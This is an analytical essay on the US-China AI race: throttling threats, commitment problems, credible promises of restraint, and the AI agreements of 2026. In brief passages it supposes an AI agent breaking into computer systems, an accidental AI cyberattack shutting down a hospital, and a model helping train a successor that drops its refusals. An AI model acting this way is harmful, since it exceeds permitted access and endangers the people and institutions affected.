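Both governments tended to step back when a measure threatened serious harm at home. Browne (2026), in *Why America Inc. should be wary of Trump's latest trade push*, notes that the Pentagon needs vast quantities of Chinese minerals to replace munitions used against Iran. To end this dependence, Trump ordered the Pentagon in July 2026 to grant exceptions to a ban on Chinese minerals only in rare cases from 1 January 2027. By December the Pentagon was telling contractors that it would grant exceptions where necessary, according to Interfax, a Russian news agency relaying a Bloomberg report. The Pentagon loosened the order because contractors warned that they could not otherwise supply missiles and engines.

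China seems to be trying to preserve foreign dependence on its supply chains. The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* describes Chinese decrees that aim to stop foreign companies from moving their supply chains out of China and let the state seize the Chinese assets of companies that comply with certain foreign export controls. The US and Chinese governments are both acting as if the outcome of their next confrontation will depend on which side it hurts more.

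The losses each side faced explain more of the sequence than unpredictability or past retreats do. They account for China's firmness in April 2025, when it could do serious damage in return, and for its restraint over 20% tariffs, which it could tolerate. But after a government backs down, a commentator can nearly always find a loss that seems to explain why. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to estimate each side's losses before a confrontation and predict who would yield.

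### What remains uncertain

A retreat can change a government's reputation by revealing how much a dispute hurts it. When Trump eased off in 2025, Beijing may have learned that he lacked resolve, or that any American president would struggle without rare earths. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's objection to earlier research on reputation applies here, since past conduct also shapes what leaders believe about an opponent's interests. The two lessons would lead to different predictions only if something changed. For example, if a new president took office while the United States was still as dependent on Chinese minerals, Beijing should expect more firmness only if it had concluded that Trump lacked resolve.

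Some moves may have had little to do with bargaining between the two countries. Bessent had pressed for a tougher chip rule for months, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a milder approach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The rule came out just after Huang resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy who worked for a company accused of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened, City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reports. An observer in Beijing could take the rule as a sign of resolve, a response to a scandal, or a temporary victory for one faction.

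The dispute is also an imperfect guide to the AI race because a trade war can be stopped. In April 2025 both sides escalated, saw how much it hurt and retreated within weeks. This was closer to a war of attrition than to a game of Chicken, which can end in a single disastrous collision. Two governments that rushed into an AI catastrophe might have no chance to learn from it.

### A threat to obtain a joint slowdown

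The same tools could also help bring about a deal in which both countries slow down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to slow down if the deal would keep it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage such a deal.

Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 5 and a joint slowdown at 4, and that throttling would cost it 3 points in either case. Without a threat, it races. If it thinks the United States will throttle it with probability *c* if it refuses and *a* if it agrees, it compares:

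- refusing: 5 − 3*c*
- agreeing: 4 − 3*a*

China agrees only if *c* exceeds *a* by more than 1/3. A 90% chance of punishment for refusing is therefore not enough if China sees a 60% chance of the same punishment after agreeing. If the deal froze China in second place and was worth only 1, no threat of this size could make it agree. This supports Goldstein and Salib's premise that the terms must offer China something better than permanent inferiority.

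Of the things Washington could restrict, chips, chipmaking equipment and rented computing power are the easiest to threaten credibly, because the United States already restricts them and many officials want tighter limits. Nvidia would also lose little legal business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from about 95% to effectively zero, according to Tech Trenches.

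The promise to relax those restrictions is much less credible. The Los Angeles Times reports that American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration introduced the controls to obtain a joint slowdown. China could therefore reasonably expect to face them whatever it did. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but that offer does not depend on Chinese restraint.

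The difficulty is reversed with broader trade. Trump has suspended tariffs often enough that China could believe a promise to lift them, but those suspensions also make a threat to keep them less convincing. McFaul writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies over $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He adds that the United States depends less on China's economy than China does on the world's, but this comparison is of little use for judging a contest between the two unless other countries join the American restrictions.

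The United States could also restrict access to AI models, and China could respond by withholding its own, which many American companies use. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

### Objections to throttling

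China can retaliate with rare earths. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says this forces Washington to "tread carefully". The article adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. If the United States tightened restrictions in small steps, it could stop before a full trade war, but China would have time to respond to each step and find other suppliers.

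Bargaining with export controls may weaken them even if China never accepts a deal. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that the possibility of trading the controls away undermines their security rationale, gives allies less reason to cooperate, and encourages companies to keep doing business in China while they wait for the rules to ease. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares a transactional approach with strict enforcement that rules out bargaining, and considers a middle path more likely. That middle path may be the worst case for a throttling threat, because China could neither count on relief if it agreed nor be sure of punishment if it refused.

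Past attempts to force economic change by a deadline are discouraging. The Wire China's *Trump's Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up* (2026) recalls that in 1993 the Clinton administration gave Japan ten months to accept numerical targets for American exports. After eighteen months and threats of tariffs, the administration dropped the targets. Other Asian countries had sided with Japan because they feared being next, and some American industries opposed the tariffs. Japan was an ally that relied on American military protection, so China would probably be harder to pressure.

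China also has to believe that the United States would itself slow down. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". A threat gives people with these doubts more reason to suspect that a slowdown is meant to defeat China.

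Finally, the United States may be able to slow AI development without a deal. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American developers, about twice the present gap. If so, Washington could regulate its own companies without first winning a trade confrontation. But Chinese projects that continued could still cause a catastrophe that harmed the United States, so if Washington feared this, it would have reason to seek a joint slowdown even if its lead was safe.

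## Promises of restraint

A threat can convince a rival that pressing ahead is dangerous, but not that yielding is safe. A government that yields in an AI race has to trust its rival not to abuse the resulting lead. In a joint slowdown, each government has to trust the other not to use the time to get ahead.

A promise of restraint is hardest to believe when the side making it expects to become much stronger, because nobody may be able to punish that side if it later breaks its word.

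### Powell's commitment problem

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that two states can end up at war even if each knows the other's strength and aims exactly. If one of them is about to become much stronger, it cannot easily commit to restraint once it has that strength, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Suppose the United States and China have to divide a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything not yet divided. China has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year, when the United States will have better AI.

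- By fighting now, China can expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110.
- By fighting next year, it could expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so the United States would have no reason to offer it anything then.
- The most China can get by keeping the peace is therefore 100, the whole of this year's prize.

China attacks, even though both sides would do better if China took 60 each year and the United States took 40. China would get 120 in total instead of 110, and the United States would get 80 instead of 70. The United States would gladly promise this split today, but China knows that the United States would gain by breaking the promise next year.

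A smaller shift in power need not lead to war. If China's chance of winning fell only to 40%, it could count on at least 30 next year, because it could expect that much from fighting then. So the United States could keep the peace by offering China enough of this year's prize. With these figures, China attacks only if its chance of winning would fall below 20%.

Nobody knows whether AI could shift power that far, as Patell and Guest stress in their study of how the United States could show restraint. But a rival that believes it could has the same reason to attack even if that belief is wrong.

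### How large must the penalty be?

Patell and Guest adapt Powell's reasoning to an American lead in AI. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. Their model has three stages:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It makes a promise not to trample China, with a penalty of some size for breaking it.
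2. China sees the promise and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If China has waited, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

Suppose trampling China is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. China would lose 100 if trampled, and each side would lose 25 in a preventive war. If neither happens, both get 0. China is then better off attacking if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 25%.

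Now suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is 20. An aggressive United States makes the promise, waits until it has the advantage, then uses that advantage against China for a net gain of 80. A restrained United States makes the same promise and keeps it, so China cannot tell from the promise which type it faces. If China already feared aggression enough to attack, it will still attack.

If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive United States gains nothing by trampling China, so China can safely wait without knowing whether the United States is aggressive or restrained. A restrained United States loses nothing by making the promise, since it never incurs the penalty.

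A penalty this large prevents war by binding both types of government, without revealing which type is in power. Revealing the type would not obviously be better, because China would attack an aggressive United States as soon as it recognised one. The model allows the type to be revealed in one unusual case, which requires an aggressive government so afraid of wasting its lead that it prefers war now to keeping a promise. If the penalty is also above 125, that government prefers war to breaking the promise too, so it refuses to make one and reveals its type.

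Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one. To avoid a preventive war, the restrained type would accept a cost of up to 25. The aggressive type would accept up to 125, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100 later. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained type.

### Growing power and changing leaders

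A penalty that looks large today may look small once a country has the advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made the American economy many times larger, for example, losing a sum that now seems enormous might hardly matter.

Public opinion is unlikely to supply a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually make a state keep its promises by threatening its future interests, but a state that dominated them all would have less to fear. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which audience costs made assurances more credible, but it concerned ordinary international politics, where other states can still retaliate.

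The type shift problem is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. A new president may have different aims, and the same president may change once domination becomes possible. If each presidential election had a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive leader to power, the chance of this happening at least once over three elections would be about 27%. In the example, that risk is enough to make China attack if its only protection is the character of American leaders.

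Patell and Guest argue that a change of type can also undermine a promise backed by a penalty. But in their model, a penalty as large as the gain would deter an aggressive government whenever it took office. To break the promise, new leaders would have to value domination more highly still or find a way to cancel the penalty. Cancellation may be the greater danger, because a government powerful enough to dominate its rivals could probably also repeal its own laws and ignore foreign courts.

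The outlook is better if China doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample China. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of being trampled would be 12.5%, half the level at which it would attack. A weak promise might then be enough to keep a nervous rival below that level. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

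### Rules a government could adopt now

Several measures that Patell and Guest suggest need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of caution, tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and require developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Each would make abuse somewhat harder, but none comes close to a penalty of 100.

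Giving Congress more control over the use of force might do more, because a president would have to get other politicians to agree or openly defy them. Much would depend on the wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces. An AI-assisted first strike might last a few hours and involve no soldiers. A president could also order a covert operation, and existing law lets presidents delay telling Congress about some of these.

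New rules can alarm the rival they are meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly restricted the use of weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that the Pentagon was about to acquire such weapons.

### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider three more radical devices, which they describe as speculative and far outside current policy.

The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If it got them back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break it. AI chips avoid this problem because the United States could keep them in another country permanently and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them.

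The assets would have to be worth as much as domination, and the host would have to act before American forces could recover them. Patell and Guest suggest depositing historical artefacts, arguing that AI would not make these more plentiful. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

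**Active shields.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and their owner could not remove the restriction. They would also have to detect attacks reliably. The owner would have a reason to fake an attack so that the weapons unlocked for a first strike, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one so that they stayed locked. A weapon that is disabled inside certain borders would be easier to build, since it only has to detect its own location.

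Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, but these prevent individuals from using them without permission. They do not stop a government from giving permission.

**Automatic degradation.** A machine could disable American data centres or weapons if it detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a party formally complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic penalty is harder for a government to cancel than an ordinary one, but a rival could disarm the United States by faking evidence of an American first strike.

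Escrow looks the most practical of the three, because governments and companies already know how to place chips in another country. Unlike a threat of war, it also lets the host impose the penalty without fighting. But a host that holds enough chips to restrain the United States could also use them to extract unrelated concessions.

### What would a rival have to verify?

Inspections of AI projects can expose secrets and miss hidden sites, and techniques for proving what a known system cannot do are still at an early stage.

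Patell and Guest point out that an AI model that refused to design weapons could still contribute to research that led to them, or help train a successor that did not refuse. A guarantee would have to carry over from each generation of models to the next, which would be technically very hard and might also prevent developers from correcting a mistake in the original rules.

Special chip features might one day restrict a system's capabilities without exposing its secrets. In 2025, the researchers working on one such design thought it could take several more years to develop.

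The more a country could gain by cheating, the better inspections have to be. Suppose inspectors who find a secret project can stop it and impose a penalty of 20. If the project would be worth 10 to the cheat, they need to find it more than a third of the time to make cheating unprofitable. If it would be worth 100, that figure rises to 83%. Inspectors would therefore be more useful for enforcing limits early on, when a few months of cheating would gain a country little, than for stopping a final rush to a decisive advantage.

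### "I will slow down if you do"

A government that distrusts its rival can promise to slow down only if the rival does too. The rival then gains nothing by accepting the offer and continuing to race. A conditional promise also reduces Powell's problem, because neither side has to let the other become overwhelmingly strong before finding out whether it keeps its word. In theory, such commitments can sustain cooperation when each side can check what the other has committed to do.

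Each side has to discover cheating while it can still respond. Suppose a country racing in secret needs 12 months to gain a lead that its rival could never make up. A rival that finds out after three months can speed up again and has lost little, but after 13 months it cannot catch up. Better inspections help, and so would slower development, because a cheat would take longer to get far ahead.

Conditional promises can also change nothing, because two governments can each offer to slow down if the other does, and both can continue racing without breaking their word. For the promises to take effect, the governments have to agree on a starting date and on what counts as slowing down. A limit on the number of chips would favour the country that uses them more efficiently. A limit on the abilities of new models would be fairer, but abilities are harder to measure.

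Rival countries could begin with something small, such as a one-month pause in the largest training runs. A country that paused alone would lose a month at most, and it would learn something about its rival. But both countries would learn little about what either would do when a decisive lead was within reach and cheating was far more tempting.

### Promises made in 2026

The promises that developers and governments made or withdrew in 2026 were much weaker than these devices. The table shows what backed each promise and what had followed by late November.

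| Promise | What supports it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | The company's own policy and reputation | Anthropic removed the pledge in February |
| Anthropic and OpenAI would admit embedded outside evaluators | Public statements by their chief executives | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge in September |
| Six technology companies would accept internal controls and outside auditors | A voluntary accord with the White House | The companies signed it in September |
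| The United States and China would warn each other of AI incidents | Public announcements by both governments | They had not published a threshold for warnings |
| The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI | The same announcements | A first session took place in September, with another due in November |
| Humans would take part in military decisions that use AI | A spoken understanding between the presidents | Neither government explained how it would work |

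### The developers

Anthropic's earlier pledge was the only one of these that directly committed a company to stop building AI under certain conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the original pledge, and the company could rewrite its policy.

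The new position is also conditional, but it depends on Anthropic's own lead rather than on whether its rivals also pause. If every developer followed this rule, at most one would ever pause. None would pause in a close race, when they would be most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic can reasonably argue that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, it may lose influence without making anyone safer. Changing a policy openly is also better than breaking it in secret. Even so, rival companies and foreign governments now have evidence that Anthropic will revise a safety promise when competition makes it hard to keep. The episode supports the general doubt about promises when the only penalty for breaking them is a loss of reputation.

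In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman had said OpenAI would match it.

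Evaluators do not slow AI development by themselves, but they could notice if a company broke a conditional pledge, which is what such a pledge most needs. A rival could rely on them more if they could see the company's most advanced internal models and publish their findings without its permission. A company that can dismiss its evaluators or edit their reports has given up very little control over what rivals learn.

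The matching pledges also show how a small first step can work. Anthropic risked little by going first, because a competitor that refused to follow would have gained no obvious lead. Pausing first would be riskier, because the company could lose customers and staff with each month of the pause.

The White House accord brought in more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it.

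The accord could still have some effect if an auditor reported a company that ignored its own controls, because investors and customers might then punish the company. But the accord concerns how companies manage themselves. A company could meet every requirement while developing AI as fast as possible, so the accord gives China little reason to expect an American slowdown.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

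At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officials had held a first session during trade talks earlier that month.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts that the two governments issued. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese one calls it AI. The differences are small, but they show that the governments did not settle on a single wording even for an agreement to talk.

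Neither text commits anyone to slow down, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made no such commitment when he described the plans in a November speech. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

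Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each of the two governments would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

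A warning is most believable if it comes before the damage. A government planning an attack would lose the advantage of surprise by announcing it, so an early warning is good evidence of an accident. An explanation after the event is much weaker evidence, because an attacker would lose nothing by saying the same thing. The channel would therefore depend on governments learning of incidents quickly, which is why the domestic reporting rules matter.

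Governments also have reasons not to send warnings. A government that sends one admits a failure and may reveal to a rival how capable a system is or which weakness it exploited. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. An annual test with simulated incidents would at least show whether anyone answered.

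A working channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack and retaliating, though it would not stop a race. Each side has an interest in avoiding such a mistake whatever it thinks about a slowdown, so the promise needs less enforcement than most.

### Human control of military AI

The Shenzhen understanding went further in substance but had less formal backing. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

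The Chinese account was vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, says China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems. If Beijing later deployed an autonomous weapon, Washington could accuse it of breaking a promise that does not appear in any Chinese text.

The leaders could have put their agreement on AI in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). A written statement on AI would not have bound either government much more tightly, but it would have shown that both had accepted the same words, which would have made a breach easier to recognise.

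The understanding also needs definitions. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to approve each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

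In an earlier and narrower promise, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already had a strong reason to want this, since neither would want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. In conventional fighting, however, a side that let machines decide might win by acting faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that this is why the Chinese military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions.

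The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Such a command could keep humans in charge of every important decision, so creating it would not in itself break the promise made in Shenzhen. But the plans suggest that the promise could become harder to keep as the armed forces come to rely on these weapons.

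American law could make the promise firmer without China's help. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed them. If they became law, a president who wanted to hand decisions to machines would have to change the law or break it. Chinese officials could read the law, but they would still have to judge whether secret programmes complied with it.

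### Guardrails without details

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ. He had also told Fox News that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. A slowdown large enough to matter might well cost that much, so China has little reason to think he was offering one.

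Bessent insisted that competition and the military understanding were separate matters. This separation helps explain why the two presidents could agree on the understanding, since a rule about who authorises an attack does not affect who builds the best AI. It also limits how much trust the understanding can create. A government could keep its word on military decisions for years and still break a promise to slow AI development, because the temptation would be different.

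Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreements might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allowed. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. VOA reports that he still expected the dialogue to help each government understand the risks.

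In other areas, the two countries have turned general promises into routine work. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a Board of Trade. It began operating in late September, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The two militaries also have rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) describes a November meeting in Shanghai where officers reviewed how both sides had carried out those rules over the year.

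Regular reviews require each side to answer specific complaints, though they do not force anyone to keep a promise, and officers may discuss a dangerous encounter without agreeing on who caused it. A similar review for AI could begin with incidents that companies have already made public. This would require no inspections of secret systems, and it would show whether the two governments agree on what counts as an incident.
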